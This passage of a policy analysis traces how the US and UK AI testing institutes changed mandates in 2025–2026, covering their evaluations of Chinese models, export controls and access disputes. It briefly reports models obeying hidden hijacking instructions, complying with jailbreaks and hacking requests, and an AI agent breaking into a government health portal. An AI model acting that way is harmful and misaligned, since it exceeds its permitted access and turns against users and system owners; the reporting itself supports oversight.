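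Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed his phrase "adversary AI" to the report. CAISI's later data make the claim of dominance look overstated, because the American lead depended mostly on closed models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, which OpenAI also released openly. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December 2025 table and lost only on the two hacking tests.

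In the blog post *The demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected that the report confused different ways of using the models. DeepSeek's own service sends users' data to servers in China, but people who download the weights and run them at home send data nowhere. He wrote that NIST nevertheless counted such downloads while warning of risks to national security. He was right about the data, but his objection is weaker against the hijacking result, because a model that obeys hidden instructions will do so on any computer.

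The jailbreak result has a different weakness. As CAISI's GLM-5.2 report acknowledges, people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals altogether, so a serious criminal would not need a jailbreak. The 94% figure is better evidence about products built on DeepSeek's models than about what a determined attacker could get from the models.

Just Security, a law and policy site, cited the results to argue for restricting Chinese models, noting that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The site conceded that running open models on American hardware protects users from some of the risks.

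### From "adversary AI" to months behind

CAISI published four more assessments over the next ten months:

| Published | Model | Ability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind leading US models; modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in Spanish or Arabic |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than the US comparison model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
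| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months behind overall, 4 in hacking | Resisted hijacking; weak safeguards in biology |
| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3 | Well below the best US models in hacking; above GLM-5.2 | Did not refuse to build attacks |

The method behind the "months behind" figures comes from school testing. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the scores, weighting five subjects equally, and then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

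DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 in ability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI attributed the difference between this result and its own to the choice of benchmarks. It had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against choosing tests that favor one side. But part of the gap it measured comes from non-public benchmarks that outsiders can't repeat. A different mix of subjects would also change the size of the gap in months.

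CAISI's finding on the cost of DeepSeek V4 is a good sign of independence. In 2025 NIST had highlighted that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but in May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on most of the benchmarks where it compared costs, by as much as 53%. The pages on V4, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 also contain no statement from Lutnick. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, credited it with resisting all 31 public hijacking attacks, though it withstood attacks tailored to it for less time than closed American models did.

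British results support these findings. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 was four months. AISI has no instruction to show that America is ahead, so the agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI skewed its measurements to please the White House. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the attack-building test in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report published six days later, but Kimi K3's score of 32% is well above both.

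CAISI's choice of what to measure can serve a competitive purpose even when the measurements are honest. CAISI reported that people downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 in the first month, and its account of GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value. These figures are part of the task Lutnick set of measuring international competition, and they don't measure danger. No report from the old institute included anything like them.

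A June 2026 letter on CAISI from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited the V4 evaluation. Transformer had reported that CAISI stopped publishing assessments in June, but its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within a week of each other in July. As of late November, the short news section on the centre's NIST webpage showed nothing newer than GLM-5.2.

### Standards for agents and help for buyers

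CAISI's other main activity has been standards, where the change of purpose is explicit. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes its aim as agents that are secure, work smoothly with other systems and are widely adopted, "while cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), CAISI would help industry write standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies, support open-source protocols (shared rules that let agents communicate), and fund or conduct research on the security and identity of agents.

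The last strand has value for safety because agents that can prove who they are and resist hidden instructions are harder to turn against their users. CAISI had been testing DeepSeek's models for vulnerability to such instructions. But companies write the standards, and a body that counts wide adoption as success has less reason to recommend that people wait. The old institute, by contrast, wrote its drafts to help developers "evaluate and mitigate risks".

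CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government buys it. According to NIST's summary, the work supports USAi, the GSA's platform for AI tools. This work resembles consumer testing more than research on catastrophic risk. It might influence companies more than a published assessment would, because a vendor that fails a test could lose a sale. The government would learn whether a product suited its needs, but other users would benefit only if the results became public.

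Some publications in this part of the list do not promote adoption. CAISI published a paper on the statistics of model evaluations and another on the practices and difficulties of monitoring AI after deployment, and both would also have fit the institute's work under its old name.

### Tests outside the public record

The public has seen few of the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). By then, the centre and its predecessor had published five: the two joint tests of 2024 and the assessments of the first DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4. If all 40 were of similar size, these five make up about an eighth of the work. But the total depends on what counts as one evaluation. The chart in the V4 report alone compares 35 models, so a count by model could reach 40 quickly.

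CAISI's public record may give a false impression of its interests. It has tested unreleased American models under its agreements with companies, but it has published no assessment devoted to one since the renaming. Companies are more likely to give access if they expect discretion, whereas CAISI can test downloadable Chinese models without anyone's permission. The focus on China could result partly from this difference in access, and not only from Lutnick's instructions. However, the British institute also depends on voluntary access and has published unwelcome findings about American models.

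The counts exclude classified work, which CAISI's newer agreements allow. Kyle's limit on discussing results has a similar effect in the UK. Secret tests are more likely to concern weapons and serious hacking than persuasion or sycophancy, so the counts probably understate work on misuse in both countries and overstate the share of British work on loss of control.

The lists also omit some public work. AISI contributed to a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that popular ones often don't measure what they are supposed to, but the blog has no entry for the review. In the US, a part of NIST outside CAISI announced a sequestered testbed for evaluating AI, according to a short NIST notice from August 2026. The testbed would not appear in a count of CAISI's outputs, although it is the sort of measurement work the old institute was set up to do.

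## How the institutes fared in the disputes of 2026

Unpublished test results can still be useful if officials act on them. Governments set up both institutes to inform decisions like those the Trump administration made in 2026, when it restricted two models and delayed a third. The UK institute reportedly lost early access to several more that year.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, then Anthropic's newest models. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, the government stopped Anthropic from releasing the models "to any foreign national", which would include citizens of allied countries. At least one of the models went offline, possibly because a company that sells a model online can't easily check its customers' nationality. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

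Transformer described CAISI as "only peripherally involved" in these decisions, although it is part of the Commerce Department and its tests could easily have shaped them. Transformer attributed the restrictions to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary; and several business leaders. Lutnick seems to have had less influence, although his department formally made the decision. None of the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the White House's first discussions of Mythos came from CAISI or NIST.

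Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline. On the Monday after the first discussions, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But political officials also dominated the argument over restoring access. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for demands closer to Sacks's views.

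Most of this account depends on reporting about private conversations, and Transformer hedged its claim that CAISI's tests made little difference. That claim has firmer support in the companies' "system cards", the reports on a model's abilities and risks that developers usually publish when they release it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. There is no public sign that CAISI's findings reached the developers, though CAISI can test models in classified settings and may have findings the companies can't publish.

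Transformer attributed CAISI's weakness partly to the lack of any law requiring the federal government or the companies to act on its findings. That can't be the whole explanation, since the UK institute has no legal powers either. But the UK institute has more money and staff, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that defends against cyber-attacks.

The delay of GPT-5.6 was an act of restraint, because officials held up an American company's product. The controls on Mythos and Fable are harder to classify. Officials who feared the models' hacking ability had reason to keep them from foreign criminals and spies, and they were willing to hurt a leading American company's business. But the rule was based on nationality, so it did nothing to stop American hackers. It also shut out allies, including the country whose testers had found flaws in the models.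 This suggests that the administration also wanted to preserve a national advantage.

### What CAISI could not publish

According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. But in July CAISI published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the ban either had exceptions or took full effect later. An exception for Chinese models would have suited an administration that wanted to show America's lead. It is hard to tell whether there was one, because CAISI had published no assessment devoted to an American model since its renaming, even before June.

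The later date fits a November story by the Associated Press (AP), which reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Outsiders can see that the assessments stopped after July, but the claim that the administration ordered this comes only from press reports.

The halt did not stop the centre from issuing its October guidance on incidents during AI training, or its partners from publishing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, created it with the centre. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they recognised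 a question as potentially dangerous. The public thus learned about this risk of misuse from a private company, while the centre, which had helped design the test, published no assessments of its own.

In June Trump also ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before their public release, apparently because of the cybersecurity risks, according to a law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House said on 3 August that the scheme was final, but did not release the document, the measures the scheme would use or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests would cover models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The announcement came a few weeks after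 AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

The scheme was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Transformer had reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in it. If so, the centre had gained an important job, but outsiders could not tell what it was supposed to measure or what would happen if a model did badly. Government testing before release is a weak restraint when companies can decline to take part and outsiders cannot see the rules.

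### New models withheld from British testers

The UK institute's access narrowed in September. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not shared Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its Mythos model, with the institute. According to The Indian Express, the institute published a letter that month saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, run by Sean Cairncross (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

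Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety at the United Nations General Assembly in New York and argued for a "single set of global principles and standards". He met Trump on the day the new models came out. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

American officials gave two reasons for the request. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners, according to Channel NewsAsia, citing Politico. This concern is reasonable because testers often get versions with weaker safeguards, which would be dangerous if they leaked. The second was national ownership. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Bloomberg, however, called it a change of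 policy. Both accounts could be right if the Americans had always reviewed the models first but had not previously made the British wait.

On 11 October Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had backed down. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The evidence for each part of the dispute varies in strength:

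| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 | The UK institute, relaying Anthropic | On the record |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models | A person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, to Politico; a British official, to Bloomberg | Anonymous, but from both governments |
| The request came from the national cyber director's office | Politico's sources | Anonymous |
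| The two companies did as the White House asked | Neither company | Unconfirmed |
| The White House reversed its decision | The Telegraph | Press report, consistent with Narayan's statement |
| The institute is testing new models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | On the record |

The only model Narayan named came from Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His wording implies that the institute also had models from those two companies, but he did not list them all, so it remained unclear whether British testers ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan acknowledged that the arrangement was fragile, saying that anyone who depends on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that the institute would be able to test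 the latest models.

The September request is better evidence of rivalry than of restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI had already released their new models when the story appeared, so the request did not delay them. The British stood to lose early access, and probably the versions with fewer safeguards. A government worried mainly about dangerous models would have had little reason to reduce the number of people looking for flaws in them. The worry about leaks is the best counterargument, but it doesn't explain why the official talked about American ownership.

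The dispute also exposed a weakness that dates from 2023. British ministers had treated voluntary access as a matter between the institute and the companies. In September, a foreign government with no formal part in those agreements was apparently able to suspend them by asking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* in November that the institute's way of working "has been under threat" because it relies on the companies' goodwill. They otherwise admired the institute and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

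A British law requiring companies to share their models would fix only part of this. It could give the institute a claim against any company that wanted to sell in the UK, but Anthropic would still have to obey any American export control.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a Truth Social post on 4 October. He said its job was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, a republished NPR report. He also gave it the task of coordinating the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

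Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. He is a lawyer by training, not an AI specialist. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, during Trump's first term and became intelligence director in August 2026.

Trump's post and Clayton's interviews are on the record, but the details of the Force come from a charter obtained by the Wall Street Journal, because the White House had not released them. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarises the Journal's account, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with Trump's post, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The charter makes industry the main manager of AI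 risks. It also lets the White House extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to a government agency.

The Force has a broad remit. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. The Force's report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation.

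Under the reported charter, the Force is to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. This would go further than anything the administration had previously asked of them. Biden's reporting duty, which Trump had cancelled, covered training plans and safety tests, while this one would cover incidents that had already happened. The Force can study the requirement but has no power to impose it.

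Clayton's statements are mostly about competition. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that being first would make the US better able to deal with the technology's dangers. In a CNBC interview a few days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harms from AI. He compared AI with aviation, where the government had promoted the industry and its safety "at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

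The comparison leaves out that American regulators certify aircraft before airlines can use them and can ground them afterwards. No US agency has such powers over AI models, and the charter would leave industry in charge of the risks. Bessent, a member of the Force, similarly said that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility, as quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

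Nobody on the published lists of the Force's members works for the centre or for NIST, though the lists may be incomplete. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Other reported members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Wiles and Bessent. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House replied with a statement about the Force and a separate report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

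This is odd because standards for advanced models are the centre's subject. Other departments have clearer links to the Force. In October the Justice Department set up a task force on AI and made it the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The centre's staff may still supply evidence, especially now that they reportedly answer to a White House office. But like Fall during the dispute over Mythos, they would be advising people who already have views on regulation.

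Private auditors might also take over some of the centre's work. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. They promised to set internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, have a team check those controls, and undergo outside audits. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would play if companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators. The administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

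Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that Clayton's and Michael's appointments turn model safety into a national security question, which officials can settle in secret. He thought this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His description fits the Force's leadership, though the charter does mention civil liberties. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had worked with Obernolte on a bill for CAISI, objected that the Force had no authority from Congress. She was right, and CAISI has no such authority either.

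The Force's stated purpose is to serve rivalry, though the report it has to write leaves some room for restraint. The centre's new name is little evidence either way, because Trump's order on terminology applied across the government. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports, and said that its existing programmes would continue.

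### The British response

Narayan announced the return of testing in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, along with plans on AI risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport to "develop robust ways" of responding to incidents involving AI agents and containing them. The government would also amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect organisations from loss-of-control risks and attacks that use AI.

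This was a change in how the government treated loss of control. Kyle had kept the subject in the institute's mandate in 2025 as something for scientists to study, whereas Narayan proposed to legislate on it. He said the amendments would cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing the risks AI poses to essential services, and ensuring that serious incidents are properly reviewed.

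Much about compulsory reporting remained unsettled. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, said its value would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident. He also pointed out that companies can't report what they haven't noticed. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June, and the public learned of it only in late September. Swaelens therefore wanted companies to monitor their agents' actions while the agents are running.

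Narayan also called in the speech for more use of frontier models in defence. Government teams had already used them to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which they then fixed. The UK was thus relying on the most capable models to protect its systems as well as testing them for danger, which made the loss of access in September more damaging.

On 24 October the government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which would use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If ministers spread the £120 million over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have about £100 million a year instead of the flat £60 million planned in 2025. They justified the spending by arguing, as Kyle had, that the economy will benefit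 from AI only if people and services are safe from it.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop dangerous development. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs wanted a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

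This division would keep the institute out of enforcement, which might help it stay on good terms with the companies. MPs on the committee also thought Britain could build an export industry on its expertise in testing AI, a more commercial ambition than anything in Kyle's texts on the institute.

Burnham went furthest in public on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, and said that humans must always remain in control. He based this partly on conversations with the institute, and he asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. The government released the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) that afternoon. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a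 line in the sand*.

American officials seem to have made little use of CAISI's tests of Mythos, and the centre no longer publishes its assessments, while the British prime minister cited his testers' advice in public and had it published within a day. Burnham had his own reasons for this. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, so an alarming letter from a respected institute helped his case. But his government had also made commitments in response to the advice, including new money and promised legislation.

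He asked the AI companies to be open about their research and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also offered its expertise to other countries. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. It will still need the consent of American companies, and in practice of the White House, to test the companies' newest models against those standards.

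## Why the mandates moved

Within four months of each other in 2025, the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names and dropped work on discrimination that both had planned in 2023. There are four plausible explanations. New governments may have brought new priorities. Competition with other countries may have made national advantage more important. Officials may have changed the names to protect the institutes from politicians who disliked the old ones. Or the evidence that AI could help hackers and weapons makers may have grown strong enough to crowd out other subjects. More than one can be true, but they lead to different expectations.

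| Explanation | What should happen, and when | What other countries should do |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | The mandate moves soon after a new party takes office, in the direction that party promised | Governments that stay in office leave their institutes alone |
| Competition | New tasks about national advantage appear, probably after a rival's advance | Other countries with an AI industry to defend add similar tasks |
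| Protection by renaming | The name changes under political threat, and the work changes little | Institutes that face no threat keep their names |
| New evidence of risk | The change follows new test results and adds work on those risks | Every government that sees the results moves the same way |

All four explanations predict more official talk about cyber-attacks and weapons, so the prominence of those subjects in the 2025 texts doesn't help to choose between them. The dates, the subjects that disappeared and the choices of other governments are more useful evidence.

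### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | A House committee approves a bill that would rename the US institute |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election |
| 13 January 2025 | The UK government publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order |
| 23 January | Trump signs a replacement order |
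| 5 February | Elizabeth Kelly leaves as director of the US institute |
| 11 February | Vance speaks at the Paris summit; the US and UK decline to sign its declaration |
| 14 February | Kyle renames the UK institute |
| 19 February | Reporters learn of a plan to dismiss up to 500 NIST staff |
| 29 May | A draft new name for the US institute leaks |
| 3 June | Lutnick announces CAISI |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |

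Trump's victory does not explain all of these events. Most followed it, but the House committee voted eight weeks before the election, while Biden was president.

Republicans were attacking the US institute before it was renamed. According to MeriTalk, Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that a Senate bill would write "a radical AI Safety Institute" into law. He objected that NIST had listed misinformation, environmental effects and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the serious risks of AI. These are societal harms, and nothing in his complaint suggests that he opposed testing AI for weapons risks.

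The House bill, written by Jay Obernolte, would have given the institute a legal basis as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The House Science Committee passed it on a voice vote, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a co-sponsor, was "disappointed" by the name. She said the mission would stay the same but the change could cause confusion at home and abroad. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2024) still listed safety among the centre's purposes, along with reliability, robustness, resilience and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy endorsed the bill, according to the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

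This is the clearest case of protection by renaming. The bill's supporters gave up a word that Republicans disliked and kept the purposes behind it. The bill never passed, but it shows that a Republican House might well have renamed the institute even under a Democratic president. Judging by the published purposes, that bargain did not include the later instructions to measure competition and resist foreign regulation.

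### Washington after the inauguration

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but the revocation did not abolish the institute, as Fortune noted. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which states that the country must develop AI free from ideological bias to keep its lead.

The Economic Policy Institute's *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the order's new policy, which is to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance". The policy has three aims: national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing". White House officials had 180 days to write a plan, and they published it on day 181. *Executive Order*, a law firm's summary by Gilbert (2025), explains that they also had to review existing policies and change or revoke any that held back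 American innovation.

In March, weeks after the order, NIST asked its outside partners to work towards "human flourishing and economic competitiveness", two of the order's three aims. NIST had no reason of its own to adopt that phrase, so its use supports the view that the change of government caused the change of mandate.

The order also makes it hard to separate the effect of a change of government from that of competition. Biden had wanted American leadership too, and it was an official aim of his testing taskforce, but Trump made it the general purpose of AI policy. Both presidents faced China as a rival, so rivalry alone can't explain why Lutnick's statement differed so much from Raimondo's vision of a year earlier. Chinese companies had become stronger in between, to some extent, which could explain part of the difference. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office,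 and its quality surprised many people in the American industry. Lutnick didn't mention DeepSeek in his statement, but two of his six tasks refer to "adversary AI" in some form, and CAISI's first published evaluation was of DeepSeek's models.

On 19 February reporters learned that the administration planned to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted probationary staff, who are the easiest to dismiss, and they made up most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. Axios (2025) could not tell whether the administration was targeting them for their work or only for their short service. Short service is at least as likely an explanation, because the plan was part of a government-wide campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team.

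A former senior Commerce official who had worked with the institute told Axios that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm in the short term, but that knowing less about the most powerful models would be dangerous later. Jim Secreto, once deputy chief of staff to Raimondo, said Trump and Lutnick should keep the technical staff even if they wanted a different policy. Both had served the previous administration and had reason to defend what it built, but theirs are among the few statements by people who knew the institute from the inside. Both describe an administration that disliked the "safety" label and did not fully understand the institute's work.

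Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (29 May 2025) reported that the US institute had narrowly escaped major cuts. Two sources said the administration would announce the new name within days. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely its old responsibilities, including international work.

Five days later, the new name had dropped "safety" and replaced "leadership" with "innovation". Under the published text, the centre also had to guard against foreign regulation, a very different role from the old institute's international work. If the account of the draft is right, someone senior to its writers probably changed more than the name in the last week. But the account rests on one person's reading of an early version, and "largely the same" could allow for considerable differences.

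The draft counts against the idea that Republicans could not accept the word "safety", because somebody in the administration was apparently content with a Center for AI Safety and Leadership until the end of May. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* took the final name as an example of Republican aversion to the word and did not expect the office's work to change dramatically. An official trying to keep the work going under a president who valued leadership would pair "safety" with "leadership". If that was the plan, it only half succeeded, because the centre survived but lost "safety" from its name and gained extra tasks.

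Nobody in government has said on the record that the institute was renamed to save it. The closest statement is from Stella Biderman, who was an outside partner and said the institute had to rewrite its partner agreement "to continue to exist".

*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) points to OpenAI's March submission to the White House, in which the company asked the government to reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for companies. In June, Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The similarity suggests that OpenAI may have influenced the change, although the Commerce Department could have had the same idea independently.

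Carvão and colleagues also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the planned AI strategy. They classified 41% of submissions from large technology companies as favouring faster development with few rules, while close to 94% of civil society groups stressed responsible AI and safety. The commenters were not a representative sample of Americans, so these figures are weak evidence of public opinion. They do show that the administration received many requests to keep the earlier emphasis on safety.

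### London before and after Paris

The change of government does not explain the British renaming well, because Labour had been promising to strengthen the institute, which suggests it did not take office wanting less attention to AI risk. Jackson (2025) reports in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that soon after taking office, Kyle told executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that a coming AI bill would make the institute an "arm's length" body, with more independence from ministers. SC Magazine UK did link the renaming to the change of government, and the timing fits, since Labour had taken office in July 2024, seven months earlier.

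Labour's priorities shifted towards growth over the winter. In January Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Kyle began his statement to Parliament on the renaming with that plan. He justified the new name by repeating his Munich argument that growth depends on managing the risks. That is a good reason to keep a testing body, and even to enlarge it, but not to rename it, unless the old name was putting off the investors the plan needed.

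The Paris AI Action Summit followed on 10 and 11 February. It succeeded the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but France had dropped "safety" from the title. The administration had not invited anyone from the US institute to join the American delegation, according to Axios. Vance told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, which he noted had been the subject of the summit "a couple of years ago", as Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. He attacked what he saw as excessive regulation, above all in Europe. He also said, though few headlines included it, that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as Hodges (2025) quotes him in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

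More than 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, according to the Associated Press (2025). It called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The US and the UK refused to sign. Meyer thought the American refusal was predictable, because the text mentioned global governance and reducing digital divides, and Trump's administration was hostile to anything that resembled a diversity programme. The British refusal surprised people. The government said the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, and also cited national security and concerns about global governance. Jackson reports that the government denied it was following the Americans.

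Kyle defended the decision not to sign the Paris declaration in an ITN interview clip credited to Brooksl. He said Britain had signed nearly everything else on offer at the summit, but that the declaration did not address his concerns about national security and the most advanced AI. That is consistent with his renaming of the institute three days later. But France, which hosted the summit, also worries about cyber-attacks and weapons, and it signed the declaration. Britain could also have signed and said that it wanted stronger wording on security.

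Vance's speech can't have caused the British renaming, although accounts often link the two. By 14 February ministers had agreed a memorandum with Anthropic, arranged a new team with the Home Office and written a speech for Munich, and governments don't usually do all that in the three days after Vance spoke. They must have started earlier, and by then they knew who would be in the White House. Kyle was certainly thinking about Trump's reaction. The weekend before the renaming, he told The Times, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that he was confident Trump would not oppose his plan to make testing compulsory, an assurance British ministers don't normally have to give about a domestic law.

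Kyle said in the ITN clip that he wanted "to be honest with the public" about work the institute was already doing. He had spent his six or seven months in office watching it test for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Ian Hogarth also said the focus had been on security from the start, according to Say. The tests published in 2024 partly support this, since they were mostly about hacking and biology. But the new name would have been just as honest in the autumn of 2024, and Kyle did not change it then. What changed between autumn and February was Trump's return to office, which mattered to an institute dependent on American companies.

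The competition explanation applies differently to Britain. Kyle said in Munich that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together" to keep its lead in AI. He cited DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly things can change, and praised American companies for taking security seriously. He presented the UK as a member of an American-led group competing with authoritarian states. That view would give Britain a reason to please Washington, but it did not lead to tasks for the UK institute, whereas competition did shape the US institute's tasks.

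### Whether the risks had changed

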